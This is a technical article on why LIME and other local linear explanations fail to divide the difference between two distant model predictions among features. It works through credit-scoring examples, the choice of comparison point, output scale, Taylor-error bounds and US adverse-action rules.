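# Explaining the difference between two distant predictions: the limits of LIME and other local linear explanations

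## What it means to explain the difference between two predictions

A machine-learning model takes a list of numbers that describe a case and returns another number, such as a price, a probability or a risk score. Large models compute that number in so many steps that nobody can read the reasons for it off the formula. One common remedy is to fit a local linear surrogate, a linear model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. The best-known method for doing this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people judge whether to trust a single prediction. The surrogate has one coefficient per feature, and the coefficients show which features the model responds to near that input. People also use these coefficients to explain why one input scored differently from another.

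Lenders face this second question as a legal matter. In the United States, a bank that declines an application for credit must give clear reasons or tell the applicant that they may ask for them. The rules don't specify the form of the explanation. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by a team at Wells Fargo, considers decisions based on a model that estimates the probability that an applicant will default. The bank declines anyone whose probability is above a threshold. To explain a refusal, the team compares the declined applicant with one the bank would approve and calculates how much each characteristic in the file contributes to the difference between the two model outputs.

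Nair and colleagues argue in their introduction that LIME and other methods that fit a local linear model will not work for explaining why one applicant was declined and another approved when the two are far apart and the linear model fits badly. Both conditions matter because a linear explanation still works for distant applicants if the model being explained is itself linear, and it loses little accuracy on a curved model if the applicants are nearly identical.

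### The terms of the question

The model's numerical output is f. The explained point, x, is the input whose prediction needs explaining, which here is the declined applicant. The comparison point, r, is the input that x is compared with, which here is the approved applicant. Papers also call r the reference or the baseline. The difference to be explained is f(x) − f(r). A contribution is the part of that difference that a method assigns to one feature, and a method has completeness if its contributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(r). Nair and colleagues make completeness part of the task, which they define as writing the difference as a sum with one term per predictor. If f rises with the risk of default, a positive contribution means that the feature counted against the declined applicant.

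Completeness is a weak requirement, since a method that attributes the whole difference to the alphabetically first feature also satisfies it. An explanation can therefore fail because its attributions don't add up to the difference, or because they do but divide it among the features in a way that can't be justified.

### Models for which nobody disputes the answer

Suppose that f is linear:

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_K x_K

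Subtracting f(r) from f(x) cancels the constant b₀ and leaves a sum with one term per feature. The contribution of feature k is its coefficient times the feature difference, bₖ(xₖ − rₖ).

Take an invented scorecard in which f is the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment):

f = −3 + 4 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.5 × (missed payments)

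The declined applicant has a debt ratio of 0.6 and three missed payments, which gives an output of 0.9. The approved applicant has a debt ratio of 0.2 and no missed payments, which gives −2.2. The difference is 3.1. The debt ratio contributes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and the missed payments contribute 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which add up to the whole difference. An analyst gets the same two contributions whichever feature they change first, because changing the debt ratio from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 1.6 to the output whatever the number of missed payments.

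The same reasoning covers a much wider class. An additive model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each of which may curve or jump as it likes:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_K(x_K)

The contribution of feature k is now gₖ(xₖ) − gₖ(rₖ). If the first missed payment had most of the effect and later ones added little, the missed payments would still contribute the height of their curve at three minus its height at zero, whatever its shape in between. So curvature alone does not make the question ambiguous, although a method that uses only the curve near x can still get the answer wrong.

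The ambiguity arises when features interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the value of another. Nair and colleagues point out that a single product term in a linear model is enough to cause it. If the scorecard gains a term equal to the debt ratio times the number of missed payments, that term is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for the declined applicant and zero for the approved one, so the difference to be explained grows by 1.8. How much of the 1.8 is assigned to each feature depends on which one is changed first, starting from the approved applicant's values. If the debt ratio rises first, the product stays at zero because there are no missed payments yet, and the missed payments then add the whole 1.8. If the missed payments rise first, they add 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the debt ratio then adds the remaining 1.2. Both orders account for the full 1.8 but divide it differently. To choose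 a division, Nair and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each feature's contribution over such orders.

### How LIME produces its coefficients

LIME does not set out to answer that question. It asks which simple model best imitates f around x. In the general form that Ribeiro and colleagues give, it chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

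where the sum runs over a set of artificial inputs z. The weight π(z) is larger for inputs closer to x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity that keeps the explanation short enough to read. The comparison point r appears nowhere in this expression.

In their textbook chapter *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Gruber and Kopper reduce the procedure to five steps: pick the input, perturb the data, query the model, weight the perturbed data by closeness, and train the simple model. Each step involves choices that affect what the coefficients mean. The documentation of the standard software, *lime package*, lists the defaults for tables of numbers. Apart from the default binning of continuous features, which is set aside for now, the software proceeds as follows.

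1. It draws 5,000 artificial inputs. Each continuous feature comes from a normal distribution with the spread of the training data. The distribution has its centre at the training mean of the feature, and moves to x only if the user sets an option called `sample_around_instance`.
2. It runs the model on every artificial input and records the outputs.
3. It measures the distance D from each artificial input to x, in standard deviations, and gives the input the weight exp(−D²/2ν²). The width ν defaults to 0.75 times the square root of d, the number of features.
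4. It fits a weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients.
5. It returns the features with their coefficients, the largest first, and by default keeps at most ten of them.

In the first step, LIME's default software draws samples around the average customer, whereas in the original paper Ribeiro and colleagues describe drawing them around the instance. Only the weights make the software's fit local. If x is an unusual customer, few samples land near it.

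The weights are not very selective either. With the default width, 2ν² equals 1.125d. An artificial input that lies one standard deviation from x in every feature has D² = d, so its weight is exp(−1/1.125), or about 0.41. The weight drops to about 0.03 only at two standard deviations in every feature. A default LIME explanation is thus a regression over a broad part of the data, with more weight on points near x. A user who wants a more local explanation has to narrow the kernel (the function that turns distances into weights) or sample around x. The textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* reports that Laugel and colleagues (2018) argue for sampling around x because they think samples should be dense there to begin with.

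No rule determines the right width. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Explaining the Explainer* that a very large width makes the surrogate a global model, too simple to capture a complicated f. If the width is very small and LIME bins the features, they add, the only samples left look identical to x after binning, so the fit becomes a constant. They also show that changing the width can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. Gruber and Kopper therefore advise great care when an explanation depends heavily on such settings.

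### When a coefficient times a difference makes sense

Once the regression has run on the raw features, the surrogate is an ordinary linear model, g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d, and everything about linear models applies to it. The change that the surrogate predicts between the two points is

g(x) − g(r) = β₁(x₁ − r₁) + … + β_d(x_d − r_d)

People use this calculation when they use LIME to explain why x scored differently from r. It fully accounts for g(x) − g(r), but it fully accounts for f(x) − f(r) only if the error g − f is the same at both points, and LIME is not designed to make g match f at r.

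Two details of the LIME software can make the calculation wrong. First, the software standardises continuous features before the regression, so its coefficients are per standard deviation and the analyst has to express xₖ − rₖ in standard deviations too. Second, it drops features to keep the explanation short, and a dropped feature gets no contribution, however much x and r differ on it. Setting `feature_selection` to `none` keeps all the features.

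The larger obstacle is the default left aside above. Unless the user turns it off, the software cuts each continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds a quarter of the cases. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what follows. For every artificial input and every feature, the algorithm picks a bin at random, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The model f receives the drawn values. The regression receives something much cruder: a 1 for each feature whose value fell into the same bin as x, and a 0 for each feature whose value fell elsewhere. The distances are equally crude, since D² is now just the number of features in a different bin. At the default width of 0.75√d, an artificial input that shares no bin at all with x still has a weight of 0.41. (Garreau and von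 Luxburg put the default at √(0.75d), which is slightly wider; the documentation and the code have 0.75√d.)

The bins are useful because a layperson can understand "a low value of this feature raised the predicted price" more easily than a slope. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicts house prices in Boston, and each bar in the chart corresponds to a range of values.

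But Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for a very wide kernel, the coefficient of a bin reduces to a difference between two averages rather than a slope. It is the average output when feature k lies in the same bin as x, minus the average output when it lies in any other bin. The binned version therefore compares the bin of x with the rest of the data, and the analyst can't choose a particular r for the comparison.

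A model with one feature shows how far off this can be. Let f = 2x₁, with the training values of x₁ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the bins meet at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The input being explained has x₁ = 0.9, which falls in the top bin. Samples in that bin average 0.875, for an average output of 1.75, and samples in the other three bins average 0.375, for an average output of 0.75. The coefficient is the difference between these outputs, which is 1, apart from the slight effect of the ridge penalty. This holds at any kernel width because all samples outside the top bin carry equal weight.

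| Comparison value r₁ | True difference f(x) − f(r) | Change predicted by the binned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1 |

When r₁ is 0.8, it falls in the same bin as x₁, so the surrogate gives no difference. When r₁ is 0.7 or 0.1, it falls in a different bin, and the surrogate gives the same difference for both. Multiplying the coefficient by the raw difference x₁ − r₁ does not fix this, because it yields 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, each half the true value, and the factor of one half depends on where the bins happen to fall. These errors occur even though f is linear, the one case in which the right answer is undisputed. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for linear models the binned coefficients are proportional to the true ones, which helps someone who wants to know whether a feature matters and in which direction, but is of little use for dividing up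 a particular difference.

In the standard software, the user can turn off binning by setting `discretize_continuous` to false, which is also required for `sample_around_instance` to have any effect. In the statistical language R, the `iml` package does no binning, while `localModel` creates new bins for each explained point. Garreau and von Luxburg note, citing Agarwal and colleagues (2021), that without bins the coefficients of LIME come close to those of gradient-based methods, which use the slopes of f at x. The unbinned version is the one worth testing against a distant comparison point, because it is the only version in which a coefficient times the difference in its feature gives that feature's contribution to the difference between the linear model's two predictions.

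### Text and images already have a comparison point

Ribeiro and colleagues first built LIME for text and images, where it works by removing parts of the input. For a document, each feature records whether a given word is present, and LIME deletes words. For an image, each feature records whether a superpixel, a contiguous patch of similar pixels, is present, and LIME greys superpixels out. The explained input is then a row of ones, and a fully blanked input is a row of zeros. Every feature differs by exactly 1 between the two, so each coefficient equals its feature's contribution, and the coefficients add up to the surrogate's prediction for the whole input minus its prediction for the blank one.

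The method thus includes the comparison point and, to a large extent, the inputs between it and the original. Ribeiro and colleagues choose at random how many parts to keep, so the samples range from nearly whole inputs to nearly empty ones, although the emptier ones get less weight. The regression is therefore fitted to some inputs near the blank end, though this doesn't make the surrogate accurate there.

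The approach works well for its original purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The LIME explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who saw that explanation would rightly stop trusting the classifier, without needing to know exactly how much each word contributed to a difference between predictions.

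Continuous features can't be switched off in this way. An income of zero is a specific and rather extreme income, unlike the absence of the word "income" from a document. The analyst has to choose r, and nothing ensures that the samples, or the weight on them, extend as far as r. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the prediction, there may be no faithful sparse linear explanation. Using a distant r goes beyond what they claimed for LIME, because the surrogate must then be accurate well outside the neighbourhood in which it was fitted.

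### A running example

A function of two features is enough to work through the difficulty by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² · x₂

Let the explained point be x = (1, 1) and the comparison point r = (0, 0). Then f(x) = 1 and f(r) = 0, so the difference to explain is 1.

The function curves in x₁, and the two features interact. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 1, but has no effect when x₂ is 0. The formula for additive models does not apply, because no sum g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) reproduces this behaviour. Completeness requires the two contributions to add up to 1, but does not determine how to divide that 1 between x₁ and x₂.

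## Choosing the comparison point and the output scale

In the running example, the difference of 1 is hard to divide between the features only because r = (0, 0) differs from x = (1, 1) in both. If the comparison point is (1, 0) instead, the output there is also 0 and the difference is still 1, but x and r now differ only in x₂, so x₂ accounts for all of it. If the comparison point is (0, 1), x₁ accounts for all of it. The model, the explained point and the size of the difference are the same in each case, so the change in attribution comes entirely from the choice of comparison point.

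The comparison point is therefore part of the question. People who ask why something happened usually have one in mind but rarely state it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on Miller's (2019) conclusion from the social-science literature that people explain things to each other by contrast. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) conclude that whoever wants the explanation should choose the comparison rather than leave it to the software. They suggest, for example, comparing a student's work that a program graded B+ with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everything handed in.

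### Invented comparison points

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly build r by setting every feature to a high value within the region where the model approves, often at or near the maximum. They think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. Either way, one r serves all declined applicants, so the bank has to explain its comparison only once. But r may not match any real person, and most declined applicants are far from it.

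In their case study, Nair and colleagues set each predictor in r to its 75th percentile, for which the model predicts a default probability of 0.016. The bank declines anyone above 0.25, and one declined applicant is at 0.294, which is 3.24 above r in log-odds. Nair and colleagues attribute about 60% of that difference to a short credit history and 31% to three credit inquiries in the past year. But the applicant is only 0.22 above the approval threshold. The other 3.02 is the difference between an applicant at the threshold and a very safe customer, so most of this explanation concerns a gap that the applicant didn't need to close.

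The nearest approved input avoids this, since it makes the difference as small as the threshold allows. Nair and colleagues call it the most favourable choice for the applicant, but caution that the boundary's position is estimated from data and that every declined applicant gets a different r, which is hard to explain to many customers.

They also consider the nearest approved input that differs from x only in features the applicant can change. This suits someone who can pay down a card but can't lengthen their credit history. This choice of r also determines much of the answer in advance. If r has the same credit history as x, credit history gets a contribution of zero however heavily the model relies on it, for the same reason that x₁ got zero when r was (1, 0).

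Outside lending, r is often a blank of some kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a vector of zeros, the population mean and a blurred image among the common choices. Zeros don't work as a blank for a loan file, because an income of zero is an extreme value.

### Real cases and averages over many

A real approved applicant used as the comparison point has a combination of features that actually occurs, but any one person's oddities affect the explanation. The usual remedy is to compare x with many real cases r and average the contributions. Merrick and Taly prove that several well-known explanation methods based on Shapley values already do this and differ only in which cases they average over. The averaged contributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f(r) over those cases.

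Averaging contributions over several comparison points can give a different result from comparing x with the average of those points. In the running example, take (1, 0) and (0, 1) as two equally weighted comparison points. The contributions average to 0.5 for each feature and add up to 1. If the analyst averages the two points first, r becomes (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.125, and the difference to be explained shrinks to 0.875.

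The 0.5 for each feature also doesn't describe either of the two comparisons, since one feature got everything in each. Merrick and Taly found a worse case in a model of bike rentals. For an hour when the model predicted 210 rentals, the hour of day contributed only 3 on average. Its contributions against individual comparison hours were often large, but some were positive and others negative. In over 60% of the comparisons, its contribution was the largest of the five features. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of contributions before relying on their mean, or grouping the comparison cases that give similar contributions and reporting each group separately.

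An average over too few cases is also unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for the hour of day ran from −36 to 15 with 100 randomly chosen comparison hours, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

The choice of comparison cases matters even when the sample is large. One of Merrick and Taly's models predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. When they drew comparison values uniformly from each feature's range, capital gains contributed −0.79 to one person's prediction, by far the largest contribution. That person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90% of the people in the data, but a uniform draw is almost never exactly zero. When they compared the person with the actual data instead, the contribution was −0.03.

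Their loan example is less dramatic but closer to practice. The model gave a rejected borrower a score of 0.28. Merrick and Taly explained this once against all applicants and once against accepted applicants only:

| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the comparison cases | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
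| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The main reason stays the same. But in the left-hand column, credit score, income and debt seem to have had nothing to do with the rejection, because the comparison group includes other rejected people, who tend to have the same weaknesses as the borrower.

### The comparison groups in US credit rules

US lenders have some guidance on the choice of comparison point. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, describes two methods for lenders that use a scoring system in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing minimum, or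 furthest below the average of all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

For an additive scorecard, both methods amount to averaging contributions over many comparison points. A factor's average contribution is the applicant's points for it minus the group's average points (with the sign reversed if high scores are good). If the model has interactions, the lender also needs a rule for dividing the difference among the factors, and the commentary doesn't give one.

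It also requires less than a full decomposition. The lender has to disclose the principal reasons, and according to the commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help. A notice may name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how it counted against the applicant. But the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one, so compliance depends mostly on how the factors are ranked.

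This part of the commentary is still in force and still names both comparison groups. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, effective July 21 according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The summary of the final rule, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programs.

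The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. As quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, it did not allow a lender to excuse a failure to comply on the ground that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, together with Circular 2023-03 on the proper use of sample forms, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both in June 2026. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but not the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the regulation.

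### Two ways to pick people who just passed

A lender that compares against people who just passed still has to decide which of them to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested how much this choice matters. Most of their results come from simulated credit files, for which they know the true risk of default. Their model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort applicants into groups called leaves, so two applicants who share a leaf gave the same answers in that tree.

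The model declines the riskiest 20% of applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each declined applicant with 50 actual records from the simulated data, drawn from a band reaching 0.3 log-odds below the cutoff. The band held between about 2,200 and 2,560 people. They chose the 50 in two ways, at random from the whole band and by taking the people who shared the most leaves with the applicant. They then divided the difference among six groups of features and averaged the results over the 50.

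Switching from random references to leaf-sharing ones changed the leading group of features for 32% of declined applicants. The most common change, for 11%, was from delinquency (late payments) to revolving credit (mainly card limits and balances). Another 5% changed in the opposite direction. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the references fixed and replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula, the leading group changed for 7% of applicants. So the choice of references among people who had all just passed affected the leading group far more than the model's errors did.

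They describe one applicant in detail, whom they picked because the change was especially large:

| | Applicant | Random references (average) | Leaf-sharing references (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts 90 or more days past due | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Age of oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| Contribution of delinquency | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
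| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in log-odds | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The total barely changes, and both sets of contributions add up to it. Every leaf-sharing reference has some late payments, so late payments explain less of the difference, and the references' lower card use explains more. The more closely the references match x on a feature, the less that feature can contribute. Sudjianto and Burakov leave open which references are appropriate, and the choice can't be derived from the arithmetic. A lender that chose its references after seeing the results could influence which reason ranks first, so it is better to set the policy for choosing them beforehand.

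Sudjianto and Burakov also applied their method to FICO's real data on home equity lines of credit (HELOC). They used 30 references per declined applicant, drawn from bands of 45 to 76 people. A lender with so few candidates has much less room to choose references. The figures on switching references come from the simulation, which they built to contain strong interactions, so the 32% may not carry over to real lending.

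### Which choices keep r close

A local surrogate is worth trying only if r is near x. The nearest approved input is the best candidate for r, but it is near x only in borderline cases. Nair and colleagues' other declined applicant has a default probability of 0.858, which is 2.9 log-odds above the threshold, so even the nearest approved input may be far away. Requiring r to differ from x only in changeable features can't bring it closer and may move it further away. An r with the best possible values is usually the furthest of all, and one with typical values is close only to typical applicants. If the comparison is with an average over many cases, the surrogate has to be accurate at all of them, or its errors have to cancel.

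People who just passed are close to the cutoff but may be far from x. In the simulation, the average difference in output between a declined applicant and the references was 1.48 log-odds, although the band was only 0.3 wide. The applicant in the table had a credit history more than three times as long as the average random reference's. Leaf-sharing references are more similar in the features the trees use, but for this applicant the difference in output was just as large.

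A very close r also has a drawback, because the difference to be explained can be as small as the model's error. Among declined applicants in the simulation, the fitted log-odds were typically off by 0.23 to 0.30, while only 0.22 separated Nair and colleagues' borderline applicant from approval. Errors at neighbouring points may partly cancel, but an explanation of such a small difference can still largely reflect the model's mistakes.

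### Probability or log-odds

The analyst also has to choose the output scale of f. A credit model can report a probability p or the corresponding log-odds. Both scales give the same decision, because a probability threshold of 0.25 is equivalent to a log-odds threshold of −1.10. But the difference to be explained and the accuracy of a linear explanation depend on the scale.

In Nair and colleagues' wider comparison, the log-odds rise by 5.914, from −4.117 at r to 1.797 at x, and the probability rises from 0.016 to 0.858. If the log-odds were exactly linear in the features, a linear model fitted to them at any point would predict the 5.914 rise without error.

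On the probability scale the same model is curved. When the log-odds rise by a small amount, the probability rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. Extending the slope at either end over the whole distance gives:

- at r, 0.016 × 0.984 × 5.914 ≈ 0.09
- at x, 0.858 × 0.142 × 5.914 ≈ 0.72

The true rise is 0.84. An explanation fitted at the declined applicant underestimates it by about a seventh, and one fitted at the approved point underestimates it by nearly nine tenths. An explanation fitted where p is 0.5, where the slope is steepest, would predict a rise of 1.48, which is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

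In this special case only the total is wrong. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks every contribution by the same proportion, so each feature keeps its correct share of the log-odds difference. But the probability scale also creates interactions that the log-odds scale doesn't have. In the invented scorecard, the debt ratio adds 1.6 to the log-odds regardless of the number of missed payments. It adds 0.25 to the probability if it changes before the missed payments and 0.38 if it changes after them.

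Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because analysts usually fit these models on that scale, where the models are likely to be simpler. Their method also works with probabilities, which are easier to understand. Log-odds can give a lot of weight to differences that nobody cares about. Going from a default risk of 1 in 10,000 to 1.6% is a change of 5.1 in log-odds, almost as much as going from 1.6% to 86%. If r is an ideal applicant with almost no risk, much of a log-odds explanation may concern differences between people whom any bank would approve. This is another reason to choose an r nearer the threshold.

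The scale also matters when the analyst averages over many cases. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4, so their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, which is only 1.05 in log-odds. An analyst should therefore choose one scale and do all the averaging on it.

Using log-odds removes only the curvature that comes from converting a score into a probability. The log-odds of Nair and colleagues' neural network are still nonlinear, because the average effects of card balance and card utilisation are roughly quadratic and some pairs of features interact.

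## Why a local linear model fails when the comparison point is far away

A linear explanation gives each feature one slope and applies it over the whole distance from r to x. If the model is curved, the slopes change along the way. The resulting error depends on how far apart the points are and how fast the slopes change, and Taylor's theorem gives a formula for it.

### The size of the error

The most local linear model possible is the tangent to f at x. Its coefficient for feature k is the slope ∂ₖf(x), the rate at which the output changes at x when only feature k changes. If f is smooth between the two points, Taylor's theorem gives

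f(x) − f(r) = Σₖ ∂ₖf(x)(xₖ − rₖ) − ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ(c)(xⱼ − rⱼ)(xₖ − rₖ)

The first sum is the difference that the tangent predicts. The tangent omits the second term, where c is some point on the straight line between r and x. The second derivative Hⱼₖ(c) measures how fast the slope in feature j changes at c as feature k changes.

Every part of the omitted term multiplies two feature differences, so doubling the distance quadruples the error if the curvature stays the same. If the second derivative of f along the line between the two points never exceeds M in size, the error is at most ½MD², where D is the distance between them. For a linear model, M is zero, so the tangent is exact at any distance.

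In the running example, f = x₁²x₂, the slopes are 2x₁x₂ and x₁², which equal 2 and 1 at x = (1, 1). Let the comparison point be r = (1 − h, 1 − h), which moves further away as h grows. The tangent predicts a difference of 2h + h = 3h. The true difference is 1 − (1 − h)³ = 3h − 3h² + h³, so the tangent overshoots by 3h² − h³.

| h | True difference | Tangent at x predicts | Error | Error as a share of the true difference |
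|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.3 | 0.029 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 71% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 200% |

At h = 0.1, many users could accept the error. At h = 0.5, it is about 22 times as large, rather than the 25 times that constant curvature would give, because the curvature weakens towards the origin. At h = 1, an analyst who multiplied coefficients by feature differences would assign 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, although the output rose by only 1 in total.

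Fitting the tangent at the comparison point instead doesn't help, because both slopes are zero at (0, 0) and the tangent there predicts no difference. Averaging the two tangents' predictions gives 1.5, which is still 50% more than the true value.

### Curvature, interactions and jumps

The terms with j = k in Taylor's formula come from curvature in a single feature, and the terms with j ≠ k come from interactions. In the running example, curvature in x₁ accounts for one third of the error (0.67 at h = 1) and the interaction for two thirds (1.33 at h = 1).

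Curvature in even one feature can make the explanation wrong. A common form is saturation, where a feature stops having an effect beyond some level. Suppose that in the invented scorecard each missed payment still adds 0.5 to the log-odds, but only up to the third. The declined applicant now has a debt ratio of 0.6 and five missed payments, and the approved one has a debt ratio of 0.2 and none. Because this model is additive, the difference in log-odds splits unambiguously into 1.6 from the debt ratio and 1.5 from the missed payments.

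At the declined applicant, the slope for missed payments is zero because a sixth missed payment would not change the model's output. The tangent there gives missed payments a contribution of zero and predicts a total of 1.6. At the approved applicant, the slope is 0.5. The tangent there applies that slope to all five missed payments, so it gives them a contribution of 2.5 and predicts a total of 4.1.

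Rescaling the contributions to add up to the true difference of 3.1 would correct the total but not how it is divided among the features. With the tangent at the declined applicant, rescaling would assign the whole 3.1 to the debt ratio, and the applicant would not learn that missed payments accounted for nearly half of it.

In the first section's example, the interaction term, debt ratio times missed payments, accounts for 1.8 of the difference between the predictions. At the declined applicant, this term has a slope of 3 in the debt ratio and 0.6 in missed payments. The tangent there attributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the debt ratio and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to missed payments, a total of 3.0. This total is too high because each amount is what the feature adds if it changes last, after the other has reached the declined applicant's value, and both can't change last. The tangent at the approved applicant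 instead attributes to each feature what it adds if it changes first, 0 for the debt ratio and 0.6 for missed payments, so it underestimates the difference.

Taylor's theorem requires f to be smooth, so it doesn't cover functions that jump. A random forest's output changes in steps and has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, so the tangent predicts no difference between r and x, however many steps lie between them.

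### Widening the neighbourhood

If the tangent is too local, the obvious remedy is to fit the linear model over a wider area. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that makes the effect easy to calculate. For tables of numbers, the method draws samples from a normal distribution centred on x and weights them equally, so only the spread of the distribution controls how local the fit is.

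When the features are independent and normally distributed, and there are enough samples for chance not to matter, the least-squares coefficient of a feature equals the average slope of f in that feature over the samples (Stein's lemma). In the running example, with a variance of s² in each feature, the slope in x₁ is 2x₁x₂, which averages 2, and the slope in x₂ is x₁², which averages 1 + s². The fitted model therefore predicts a difference of 3 + s² for r = (0, 0).

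| s | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Predicted difference (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Widening the neighbourhood makes the surrogate less accurate at x and no more accurate at r. Its output at r is −2 at every width, while the true output is 0. Its output at x is 1 + s², so the error there grows with the width.

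The reason is that the samples spread out in all directions from x. Some lie towards r, where f is flatter, but just as many lie on the far side, where f is steeper. The difference to be explained depends only on what happens between the two points. If the analyst moves from r to x in a straight line, the total change in f equals the average slope along the line times the distance. In the running example, the two slopes at a point (t, t) add up to 3t². This is 3 at x, but its average between t = 0 and t = 1 is exactly 1, the true difference. (Integrated gradients, the subject of a later section, uses this fact.)

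Widening isn't always harmful. In the scorecard with the cap, a wider neighbourhood around the declined applicant takes in some samples with fewer than three missed payments, where the slope is 0.5. With a standard deviation of two payments, the contribution of missed payments rises from zero to about 0.4. But however wide the neighbourhood gets, half of the samples lie above five missed payments, where the slope is zero. The average slope never exceeds 0.25 and the contribution never exceeds 1.25, so it always falls short of the true 1.5. (The wider fits also include samples with a negative number of missed payments, which the formula accepts although no applicant could have one.)

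Another option is to centre the samples halfway between the two points. In the running example, a linear model fitted to samples centred at (0.5, 0.5) with width s predicts a difference of 0.75 + s². This equals the true difference of 1 when s = 0.5, but it is 0.76 when s = 0.1 and 1.75 when s = 1. The midpoint gives no reason to choose s = 0.5, and the analyst can only recognise the right width by calculating f(x) − f(r) and comparing.

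### Where LIME really samples

LIME is neither the tangent nor a regression on samples centred at x, because by default it samples around the average of the data and only then weights by closeness to x. Garreau and von Luxburg work out what this combination amounts to. If the samples have mean μ and variance σ² and the kernel has width ν, the weighted samples behave like a normal distribution centred at

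(ν²μ + σ²x) / (ν² + σ²)

with a variance of ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²). The centre lies between x and the average of the data, and a wide kernel pushes it towards the average.

At the default width, with features measured in standard deviations, σ² is 1 and ν² is 0.5625 times the number of features. With two features, the effective centre is 53% of the way from x to the average. With ten, it is 85% of the way and the variance is 0.85, so an unbinned default LIME explanation is close to a regression on the whole dataset. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) also describes LIME's sampling neighbourhood as non-local and links this to LIME's poor local fidelity.

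This can accidentally help when the comparison point is distant. Suppose that both features in the running example have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that r = (0, 0) is the average case. The effective centre is then (0.47, 0.47), and unbinned LIME's coefficients are about 0.44 and 0.75. The predicted difference is 1.19, which is much closer to the true difference than the tangent's 3 because r happens to be where LIME puts its samples. But the coefficients are the same for every r. Against r = (2, 2), where the output is 8, LIME predicts a difference of −1.19, while the true difference is −7.

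Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, observed that LIME's explanations can lack locality in practice. They trained a random forest to separate two classes of points that form interlocking crescents, then used LIME with its default settings to explain the predictions for three points. The true boundary between the classes runs in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three linear boundaries had similar slopes. Laugel and colleagues also measured how well each surrogate agreed with the forest inside circles of increasing size around its point. Agreement was worse in small circles than in large ones, although a local explanation should be most accurate close to its point. They conclude that LIME tends to hide features that matter locally behind features that matter across the whole dataset.

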